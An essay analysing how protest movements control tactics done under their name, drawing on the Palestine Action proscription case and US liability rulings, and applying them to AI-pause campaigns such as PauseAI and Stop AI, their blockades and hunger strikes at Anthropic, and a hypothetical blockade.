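Ammori won in the High Court in February 2026, but the judges left the ban in force while the government appealed. In June, the Court of Appeal ruled the ban lawful. The UK Supreme Court heard her appeal on 4 and 5 November and reserved judgment, according to The Jewish Chronicle's *Supreme Court defers verdict on Palestine Action ban appeal* (2026). By then, police had arrested more than 3,000 people, many of them for holding signs. If the justices rule the ban unlawful, the charges for supporting the group will fall away, as Keenan and Smith explain in *Proscription, Proportion, and Palestine Action* (2026).

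An ordinary organization's membership lists and resignations show who belonged and when they left. A movement that anyone can join by using its name has neither, and anyone who says "we are" followed by the name may be claiming to belong. If the movement were banned, a chapter that has only ever held vigils would have to stop using the name, put away its banners and get legal advice about its bank account, because the law treats a banned organization's resources as terrorist property. People who joined before the ban have a defence if they have taken no part in the group's activities since.

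Choosing a new name may not help a banned organization, because the Home Secretary can add an alias to the list if she believes the organization is operating under it. The Court of Appeal's *Press Summary Huda Ammori v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026) confirms that she does not have to consult a group before banning it. People could still campaign for Palestinians or demonstrate against Elbit, but the judges accepted that some would now stay silent for fear of breaking the law.

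Palestine Action had an almost open name, since people could act under it without being members. In *R(Ammori) v SSHD* (2026), the High Court accepted that the group might partly be a loose organization whose "brand" people could use like a "franchise", but did not believe that this fully described it. The group raised money, ran training days and published an "Underground Manual" that told readers how to form secret cells, choose targets, use a sledgehammer and avoid arrest. It also filmed and publicized the results.

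Ammori gave the court little information about how the group worked, which counted against her. She argued that only three of 385 actions had crossed the line. The judges replied that they could not treat the three as exceptions without knowing how the group had planned them, or whether it had planned its other actions differently.

Nobody challenged the Home Secretary's view that Palestine Action was "concerned in terrorism", so neither court had to decide when a stranger's act becomes the act of an organization. That is probably the most important unresolved question for a movement whose name anyone can use. The Act's definition of an organization includes any association of people, and a minister might argue that three arsons by three strangers were enough to show that the movement was concerned in terrorism.

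A movement like XR would have a much better legal argument than Palestine Action had. The High Court judges described civil disobedience as lawbreaking that shows restraint, aims to change law or policy, and accepts the legal consequences. XR's rules set out much the same conduct, while Palestine Action's manual set out nearly the opposite. The appeal judges gave great weight to Palestine Action's secrecy and to signs that its campaign was escalating.

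### Does control create liability?

Activists sometimes argue that a movement's centre should approve nothing, because whoever approves an action is legally responsible for it. The cases partly support this. Approving a specific illegal action is authorization under *Claiborne* and may be a conspiracy in England. If a committee approves every roadblock, claimants and prosecutors can therefore identify its members and pursue them.

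The NAACP was not held liable simply for having power over local groups, and Mckesson was sued even though he had no formal power. Palestine Action's loose structure did not prevent the UK government from banning it. In these cases, liability mostly depended on whether someone was involved in particular unlawful acts or encouraged them. A general rule against violence is also a form of control, and it makes it harder to prove that an organization authorized violence.

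Whether central approval is worth the risk depends on how many breaches it prevents. Suppose that each serious breach costs a movement *H* in lost goodwill, and that the centre has a chance *p* of having to pay a legal cost *L*. Central approval prevents a share *r* of breaches but multiplies the chance of liability for the rest by *k*. It leaves the movement better off if

(1 − *r*)(*H* + *kpL*) < *H* + *pL*.

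With invented values of 10 for *H*, 100 for *L*, 2% for *p* and 6 for *k*, the right side is 12 and the left side is 22(1 − *r*), so approval would have to prevent more than 45% of serious breaches. If the movement cared only about legal costs, approval would have to prevent more than 83%.

Either figure is hard to reach because the groups most likely to cause trouble are the least likely to ask for approval. XR's Tube group, for instance, would not have applied. The calculation leaves out one benefit, though. A centre with an approval process can more easily show that it never authorized an action taken outside that process.

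Vetoing plans is legally safer for the centre than approving them. The centre can publish a list of things that nobody may do in its name and reject any plan it hears of that includes them. It can leave any decision to break the law to the people who would break it. Some risk remains, because a claimant could argue that the centre approved whatever it knew about and did not forbid. The centre should therefore state in its rules that silence is not approval. That defence would be weaker if the centre supervised chapters closely enough to keep a trademark.

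### What courts have counted

| Measure | Counted for organizers | Counted against them, or no help |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | No ruling here turned on a nonviolence code, though one should help to disprove authorization | The High Court relied heavily on Palestine Action's manual |
| Training | No ruling here gave credit for it | The High Court cited Palestine Action's training days, and Energy Transfer cited Greenpeace's training |
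| Disavowal | The US Supreme Court found no ratification by the NAACP, and *Tsilimos v. NAACP* did not require the NAACP to repudiate its branch | The Fifth Circuit counted Mckesson's refusal to condemn violence |
| Separate legal entities | American courts have kept the national NAACP apart from its branches | The jury held three Greenpeace organizations liable |
| No formal structure | Ford could not sue Black Lives Matter, and Judge King thought decentralized planning helped Mckesson | The High Court did not believe that Palestine Action merely lent out its name |

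The content of rules and training matters more than whether they exist. ACT UP's handbook taught people to stay calm when attacked, which would make it harder to prove that the group wanted a fight. Trainers can protect themselves by teaching nonviolence and legal rights in general sessions and leaving the planning of any illegal action to the group that will carry it out.

Promptly disavowing an act takes little effort and, even where the law does not require it, makes ratification hard to prove, provided that the movement doesn't then celebrate the act. Government analysts concluded that Palestine Action had promoted terrorism partly because it publicized a raid on an Elbit site and praised those who carried it out. Adopting the St Paul Principles also carries legal risk, because a lawyer could present a promise never to denounce other activists in public as a refusal to condemn violence,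 much as the Fifth Circuit treated Mckesson's interview.

A separate legal entity can protect a movement's money. If a small nonprofit owns the website and pays the trainers, a claim against a chapter should not reach the nonprofit's bank account unless the nonprofit took part. This works only if the nonprofit and the chapter make their own decisions and keep their own records. It does not protect against a ban on the movement's name, which would also cover the nonprofit if it belonged to the banned organization.

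Organizers should also keep a short record of the plans they refused to support and the reasons they gave at the time. Ammori had little to show the judges when they asked how her group worked. But a court can order organizers to hand over these records, so nobody should write down anything they would not want read aloud at a trial.

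## Controlling tactics in campaigns to pause AI development

The campaigns against advanced AI are younger than XR or ACT UP, and much smaller than either was at its height. In late 2026 they were still deciding who could use their names while some of their supporters turned to more drastic protest. By December at least six groups were organizing in Britain or the United States. The table lists them roughly by how freely people can use their names, starting with the least restricted.

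| Group | Main demand | Who may act under the name |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction Rebellion (XR) | State controls on AI and data centres, alongside its climate demands | Anyone who accepts its ten principles |
| Pull the Plug | A public say in how AI is used | Unclear, though anyone can join its marches |
| Stop the AI Race | A promise from each company to pause if the others do | Anyone can march, but the organizers set the demand |
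| Stop AI | A permanent ban on artificial general intelligence | Members of a small group, though the name is also a common slogan |
| PauseAI | An international treaty to pause the most advanced AI | Licensed chapters, whose members sign a code of conduct |
| PauseAI US | A pause, pursued largely through Congress | Volunteers who go through an intake process |

PauseAI has changed the most. It began in 2023 as a server on the chat platform Discord, and until late 2025 about twenty people shared its leadership, with a different mix at each meeting. It has since become a federation with a small paid team, as da Rui and Fournes explain in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* (2026). Its groups in more than 15 countries run their own activities but must adopt a common mission, public positions and code of conduct, which they may add to but not contradict. Each chapter uses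 the name under a licence that the global team can revoke, and important press requests go to the global communications director.

On paper, these powers are close to those of a fast-food chain over its franchises. But in mid-2026 the global team did not yet control all the web domains and social media accounts that chapters used, so a chapter that lost its licence could have kept its followers. Enforcement also takes staff. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 in three years and had enough money to last until October, with a new donation expected to add two months. Its fallback was to have volunteers run the organization again, which would leave fewer people to check on chapters.

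PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leaders and strategy, and probably has the most closed name of the six. Its organizers check placards at protests, and its leader, Holly Elmore, threw out the two men who later founded Stop AI. One of its staff told a critic of Elmore, in the comments below the article by da Rui and Fournes, that the organization's top priority was getting volunteers to meet congressional offices in their home districts. Elmore has written that her tweets represent the worldview PauseAI US wants to convey. This keeps the message consistent, but anyone she offends may turn against the whole organization.

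Stop AI's leaders control its money and can expel members, as they did with Sam Kirchner. Stop the AI Race relies more on its demand. Its organizer, Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, wants the head of every major AI company to commit publicly to a pause if all the others credibly do the same. Campbell reported in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (2026) that dozens of people joined the group's protest in San Francisco in March. By July it was drawing hundreds, who marched from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Hunter's *Photos* (2026).

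In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), the writer Robin Sloan praised the precision of the march's demand and said he would not have joined a march against AI in general. A narrow demand can evidently attract some people and put off others without any vetting, but it doesn't limit what participants do once they arrive.

On 5 December, hundreds of people marched through London to Downing Street in the "March Against The Machines". XR and Pull the Plug, the campaign Roger Hallam announced in February, organized it. Police had reported no arrests by mid-afternoon, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). The partnership brings XR, a name anyone can act under, into AI protest. An XR affinity group could block a data centre without asking Pull the Plug, and many people who remembered the march would assume that both XR and Pull the Plug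 had agreed to it.

### Similar names and open chat servers

A newspaper reader could easily mix up PauseAI, PauseAI US, Stop AI and Stop the AI Race. A nationwide American protest in October 2026 added another name, "Freeze AI Now". KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the protest outside OpenAI's headquarters. Kirchner had earlier organized protests under the name No AGI.

The confusion matters most when someone is frightened. During the alarm over Kirchner in November 2025, OpenAI told employees to remove their badges when they left the building and to avoid clothes with its logo. The news report quoted in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* named Stop AI, No AGI and PauseAI as groups whose supporters had protested outside AI companies. This was accurate, but an anxious employee could have thought PauseAI was connected to the threat.

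The problem is worst for PauseAI and PauseAI US because one name contains the other. Da Rui and Fournes say early in their article that it concerns only PauseAI. A reader replied that whatever one organization does will reflect on the other despite any disclaimer, unless one of them changes its name. Another reader, who objected to Elmore's tweets attacking him and others personally, refused to donate to PauseAI while it shared a name with her organization.

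One of the two groups should change its name, preferably soon. ACT UP/Golden Gate changed its name only after rivals had spent years damaging it, and then lost the obvious web addresses for the new one. A group that changes its name during a quiet month would lose some recognition, but if it waits until the week after an attack, it would look like it was trying to hide. It should register the new domains before announcing the change.

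Every PauseAI member signs the code of conduct, so in principle the organization knows exactly who its members are. But anyone can open an account on its public chat server, as the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home had done, and a reporter who finds the account may treat its owner as a member whether or not they signed the code.

Closing the server would be a mistake. One volunteer said he watched a video about AI risk in January 2026, joined the server, attended a PauseAI conference in Brussels in February and quit his job to volunteer full time from March. PauseAI could instead label every new account "visitor". Visitors could read and ask questions, but would have to sign the code before entering the spaces used for local groups and planning. This wouldn't identify dangerous people, but it would let the press officer give a short, true answer when a reporter calls.

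### The blockade and the hunger strike

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. More than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters that day. Many wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors. The protesters included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September, according to KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026).

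By 2:30 p.m., when most of the crowd had left, police had handcuffed at least four people for blocking the front doors. Police planned to give each a ticket and a court date and then release them, as Pho reported in *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026). The remaining protesters chanted "Stop AI!" while officers dragged away one of the people in handcuffs.

One of the four was Guido Reichstadter, whom Pho called a co-founder of Stop AI. He had been independent of the group since 2025, but members of Stop AI were also there and kept picketing after the arrests. This doesn't make clear who planned the blockade, and neither does the chant, since people can shout "Stop AI!" to support a group, a demand or both. Reichstadter had used similar tactics for other causes. Goldman notes that in 2022 he chained himself to a security fence and climbed a bridge in Washington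 to protest against the Supreme Court's abortion ruling.

A few days later Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building. He was on his tenth day on 2 December, according to Pho. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end it:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
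- Anthropic stops all AI research and spends at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts AI research and development.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement in the United States.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else.
- Someone produces a credible new theory of how agents make decisions.
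- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health falls below limits he has set for himself.

The hunger strike seems to have been Callender's own idea, with no organization behind it. A second protester, Sky Parker, joined him for a planned four-day fast. The last condition matters most to anyone worried about Callender, because it lets him stop without admitting defeat. But a starving person may be a poor judge of his own limits, so a doctor should decide when he has reached them.

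The hunger strikes of September 2025, including Reichstadter's outside Anthropic, drew press coverage, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not respond, according to UnHerd. Trazzi fasted outside DeepMind's London office to support Reichstadter. He told Dazed he hoped more people would put their bodies or freedom at risk, and said protest might become more drastic as people grew desperate.

Trazzi himself moved to a less drastic tactic. In *Hunger strike 2, this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise a halt if all the other major companies agreed to one. Six months later he was leading marches that hundreds of people could join, with almost the same demand. His change of tactic is a useful example for anyone talking to a supporter who thinks only a drastic act will work.

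PauseAI does not appear to have commented publicly on the blockade or on Callender's strike. Mills reported that on 21 November, two days after the arrests, PauseAI held a rally of about 1,000 people, which it called its largest yet. A rally of that size must have taken longer than two days to organize, so it probably wasn't a response, but it did show the kind of protest PauseAI prefers.

PauseAI's silence about the blockade was defensible, since nobody was injured as far as the reports show. But its policy forbids barricading doors, and one sentence would have removed any doubt without condemning the four people arrested: "PauseAI did not organize the blockade at Anthropic, and our own protests stay within the law."

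The hunger strike called for a different response, because supporters can encourage a young man to harm himself without meaning to. Likely allies had already disagreed about hunger strikes in 2025. In *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, one reader asked moderators to act against a post about Reichstadter's strike because attention might lead others to copy him. Another thought people were far too quick to decide that hunger strikes don't work. Both readers could have supported a statement that no pause campaign asks anyone to risk their health and that Callender would be just as welcome if he stopped.

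### What carries over from climate and AIDS activism

Most of the practical methods carry over because they deal more with crowds and police than with the cause. A protester being dragged away from Anthropic's doors by police needs the same rehearsal as one blocking a road for XR. Growth also causes the same problems. PauseAI trained around 60 volunteers at its first conference, in London in June 2025, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. A year later, newcomers were arriving faster than the federation could take them in.

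Some of the differences are harder to judge, including the belief that everyone may die soon. Laiba Rehman, a British student who volunteers for PauseAI, thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She told Huck, in *The people fighting back against an AI future*, that she has put her degree on hold and cries about the threat a few times a week. She has responded by handing out leaflets, giving talks and helping to organize a protest.

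Like some supporters of an AI pause, many members of the AIDS activist group ACT UP expected to die within a few years, and they had better evidence for it. They mostly stayed nonviolent, so a short time horizon doesn't by itself make people dangerous. But ACT UP could win in stages, because each new drug kept some people alive and gave members a reason to keep using the same methods. A campaign for a global pause has fewer victories that its supporters can feel along the way, so organizers need to create some, such as a legislator's public promise or a company's commitment.

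Short horizons also change how people weigh an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a blockade immediately brings 4 units of benefit in publicity but reduces public support by 1 unit a year for ten years. An activist who plans for the full ten years sees a net loss of 6, while one who expects only two more years sees a gain of 2. They agree on all the facts about the blockade, so arguing about its popularity won't resolve their disagreement.

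This reasoning fails if the damage comes early. In Barcelona, support for the 15-M movement dropped within about a week of the riots. If 6 of the 10 units of harm arrive in the first year, the activist with a two-year horizon also loses. Someone who believes time is short should be especially careful not to lose support, since there would be little time to win it back.

Pause campaigns also have more concentrated targets than XR. Millions of cars, farms and power stations produce greenhouse gases, while a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. The July march passed the offices of three of them. Protesters can therefore stand outside the building where people make the decisions, which XR could rarely do. But a few well-known executives come to represent the whole danger, so a rule against protesting at anyone's home is more urgent for a pause campaign than it was for XR.

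Those companies also employ people the campaigns hope to persuade. Coxon went from working at Anthropic to protesting outside it in about two months, and Rehman helped organize an emergency protest in response to Coxon's resignation. Pho points out that Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Oil companies seldom said anything so close to their critics' case. A researcher who already half agrees may stop to talk to someone holding a sign beside the entrance, but is less likely to stop after having to climb over protesters to get to work.

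Legislators are the other main audience. Da Rui and Fournes describe meeting Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI but asked for more public support. They borrow the sociologist Charles Tilly's view that leaders notice a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. A blockade shows commitment, but it may make the movement look less worthy and deter people who would have joined.

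Politicians also need to know whom to contact. A reader of the article observed that political leaders could reach the American civil rights movement's recognized representatives and learn what would satisfy it. PauseAI's German chapter has a lobbyist for this purpose. Speaking for a whole movement is harder when its supporters want different things. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other harms from AI.

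Each incident matters more in a small movement. About 4% of the people at the Anthropic protest on 19 November were arrested, and both local headlines led with the arrests. At the invented rate used earlier, one serious breach per thousand chapters a year, 15 national chapters would have a 1.5% chance of a breach in any year. Yet within five months the movement faced both the alarm over Kirchner and the attack on Altman's home. Neither man belonged to a PauseAI chapter. Kirchner was a founder of another group, and the man involved in the attack had visited PauseAI's chat server. A risk estimate based on the number of chapters therefore leaves out the people involved in this movement's worst incidents.

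### Companies that monitor activists

In September 2026, The American Prospect published Boguslaw's *Anthropic Is Building a Predictive Surveillance System to Monitor Activists*. Boguslaw relied on job postings and interviews with senior security officials at Anthropic. He reported that the company was building an extensive system to monitor activists near its executives and protests near its buildings. According to his report, the system is meant to predict incidents, and Anthropic sometimes reports suspects to the police before any crime has occurred. The company did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

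Other outlets repeated the findings and highlighted other details. Anthropic uses an outside firm that specializes in detecting risks and regularly reports users it considers threatening to the American police, according to Loupia (2026), in *Anthropic surveille-t-elle les militants anti-IA avec un système de « précrime » ?*. It also lists activism as a "global threat", according to Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists*. These articles draw largely on the same investigation, so they don't independently confirm it.

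The company has good reason to protect its staff, since the document police found after the attack on Altman's home listed the names and apparent addresses of AI executives. But trying to predict attacks from what people say, like screening a movement's supporters, will flag almost only harmless people. A filter for talk of human extinction would flag most of PauseAI, as well as Anthropic's own warning to investors.

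Activists who want to pause AI development may type their private thoughts into chatbots sold by the companies they oppose. Climate activists had to deal with undercover police, but oil companies sold no comparable product. If Anthropic does report threatening users, an activist who vents to its chatbot could be questioned by police. Campaigns should warn volunteers about this and assume that someone from an AI company reads every public server.

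Monitoring by AI companies could easily discourage reports of real danger, because members who think a company treats all of them as suspects may hesitate to warn it about one. Stop AI did warn AI companies when it lost track of Kirchner, and that kind of contact is worth protecting. Each campaign could give company security teams one phone number and ask for one in return. The campaign would report specific threats and the time and place of lawful protests, but would never share a list of members. In exchange, it could ask the company to publish what it collects about peaceful protesters and how long it keeps it.

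### Strict legality, civil disobedience or separate groups

Strict legality suits a campaign whose main audience is legislators. A politician can meet its representatives without explaining a trespass charge, and people with children, visas or professional licences can join without much risk. PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, drew a handful of people. About 300 came to a protest in London in February 2026, and about 1,000 came to the November rally. This growth shows that a lawful campaign can expand quickly, though AI was in the news far more by 2026, which probably helped every group.

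The weakness of a lawful campaign is that companies can ignore its rallies, and some supporters will find them absurdly mild for a danger they expect to kill them. Stop AI's two founders felt this way, and they started the group after Elmore threw them out. Some people who leave a lawful campaign will join another peaceful group, but organizers can't count on that.

The first argument for civil disobedience is that a sit-in gives people who have lost faith in letters and marches a way to take a personal risk without hurting anyone. It also shows company staff that the protesters mean what they say. The legal penalties in San Francisco can be light, judging by the four tickets, although Reichstadter and Wynd Kaufmyn have both spent time in jail. Protesters have to be strictly nonviolent, with a rule against touching employees who try to get past.

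The evidence from Britain is less encouraging. Just Stop Oil became famous and unpopular without any discernible effect on opinion about oil and gas licences. Disruptive protests by pause campaigns would also risk annoying the employees they most want to win over. A picket that leaves the entrance clear seems a better choice on an ordinary day than a blockade, which makes more sense on a rare occasion that already has the public's attention, such as the day of a share sale.

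A third option is for separate groups to do each. Da Rui and Fournes draw on the activist Bill Moyer, who thought successful movements need four roles: citizens, reformers who work inside institutions, rebels who force an issue into public view, and change agents who organize the majority. They see PauseAI as a change agent. They accept that the roles can strengthen one another, but they are wary of the rebels in their own field and refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence.

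This third option is the best, but only if the public can tell the groups apart. The names PauseAI and Stop AI both combine a verb with "AI", and reporters list the groups together. Until the names are more distinct, PauseAI can't count on a Stop AI blockade to make it look more reasonable.

The groups also share a small pool of activists, so a new name alone doesn't separate them. They could agree that nobody organizes for both, that neither pays for the other's protests, and that each may say publicly when an action was not its own. People should still be free to attend both groups' protests.

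### A hypothetical blockade

In a hypothetical case, a campaign called Halt AI keeps to lawful protest and has a national office and 20 local groups. At 8 a.m. on a Monday, nine people from its Oakland group sit down in front of a laboratory's entrance with a Halt AI banner, without having told the national office. An employee trips while climbing over them and breaks her wrist, and police arrest all nine. A reporter calls the office at 9:30. The director is due to meet a senator's staff on Wednesday.

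| | Open name | Chapter agreement | Vetted membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the office knows about the group | Perhaps nothing | Who leads it and what they signed | Who all nine are |
| What it can tell the reporter | The blockade broke our principles | The group broke its agreement, and we have suspended it | Nine of our members broke our rules, and we have suspended them |
| What it can take away | Publicity and other help | The licence, the listing and any accounts the office owns | Membership, roles and access |
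| The senator's likely question | Who will do this next? | Do your other chapters keep the agreement? | Why did you choose these people? |

If anyone can use Halt AI's name, the blockade doesn't count as a Halt AI action, because the group's principles forbid breaking the law, but the photograph still shows the banner. The director can publish a statement and write to the injured employee, but the same nine people can return with the same banner on Tuesday. On Wednesday, she can't promise the senator's staff anything about what anyone else will do.

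With a chapter agreement to enforce, she can suspend the Oakland group before lunch, lock the accounts that the office owns and arrange a hearing for the following week. If the nine want to keep blocking doors, she can suggest they use a name that nobody will confuse with Halt AI. The agreement works only if the office controls those accounts. Otherwise the suspended group could announce its next blockade to all of Halt AI's followers in Oakland. PauseAI's global team had not finished arranging this kind of control by mid-2026.

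Vetting makes the blockade least likely, since an interviewer might notice that a newcomer wants to break the law, or a member might warn the office. But if the blockade happens anyway, it is also most embarrassing under vetting, because the office picked these people, and a lawyer for the injured employee may argue that it gave them authority to act. American courts don't hold a group responsible just because the culprits belong to it, but the director would still find it embarrassing to explain this to a senator.

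None of the arrangements helps much if the nine have no connection with Halt AI and just printed a banner. Good records would let the office say sooner that there is no connection, and a trademark could stop the nine from using the name repeatedly.

The choice depends on how much an incident costs compared with the work that tighter control prevents. Call the value of a year's work under an open name *V* and the cost of an incident *C*, and suppose that:

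- an open name has a 10% chance of an incident each year;
- a chapter agreement loses 10% of the work, cuts the chance to 6% and reduces the damage by a third, because the office can respond quickly;
- vetting loses half the work and cuts the chance to 2%.

The yearly results are *V* − 0.1*C* for the open name, 0.9*V* − 0.04*C* for the agreement and 0.5*V* − 0.02*C* for vetting. With these invented numbers, the agreement is best if an incident would undo between about 1.7 and 20 years' work. The open name is best below that range, and vetting is best above it.

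An incident involving one campaign can also destroy the work of PauseAI, Stop the AI Race and everyone else who wants a pause. A senator's staff, for example, may cancel meetings with those groups as well as with that campaign. Vetting may therefore be worthwhile even for a campaign that expects only two more years and can lose at most two years of its own work.
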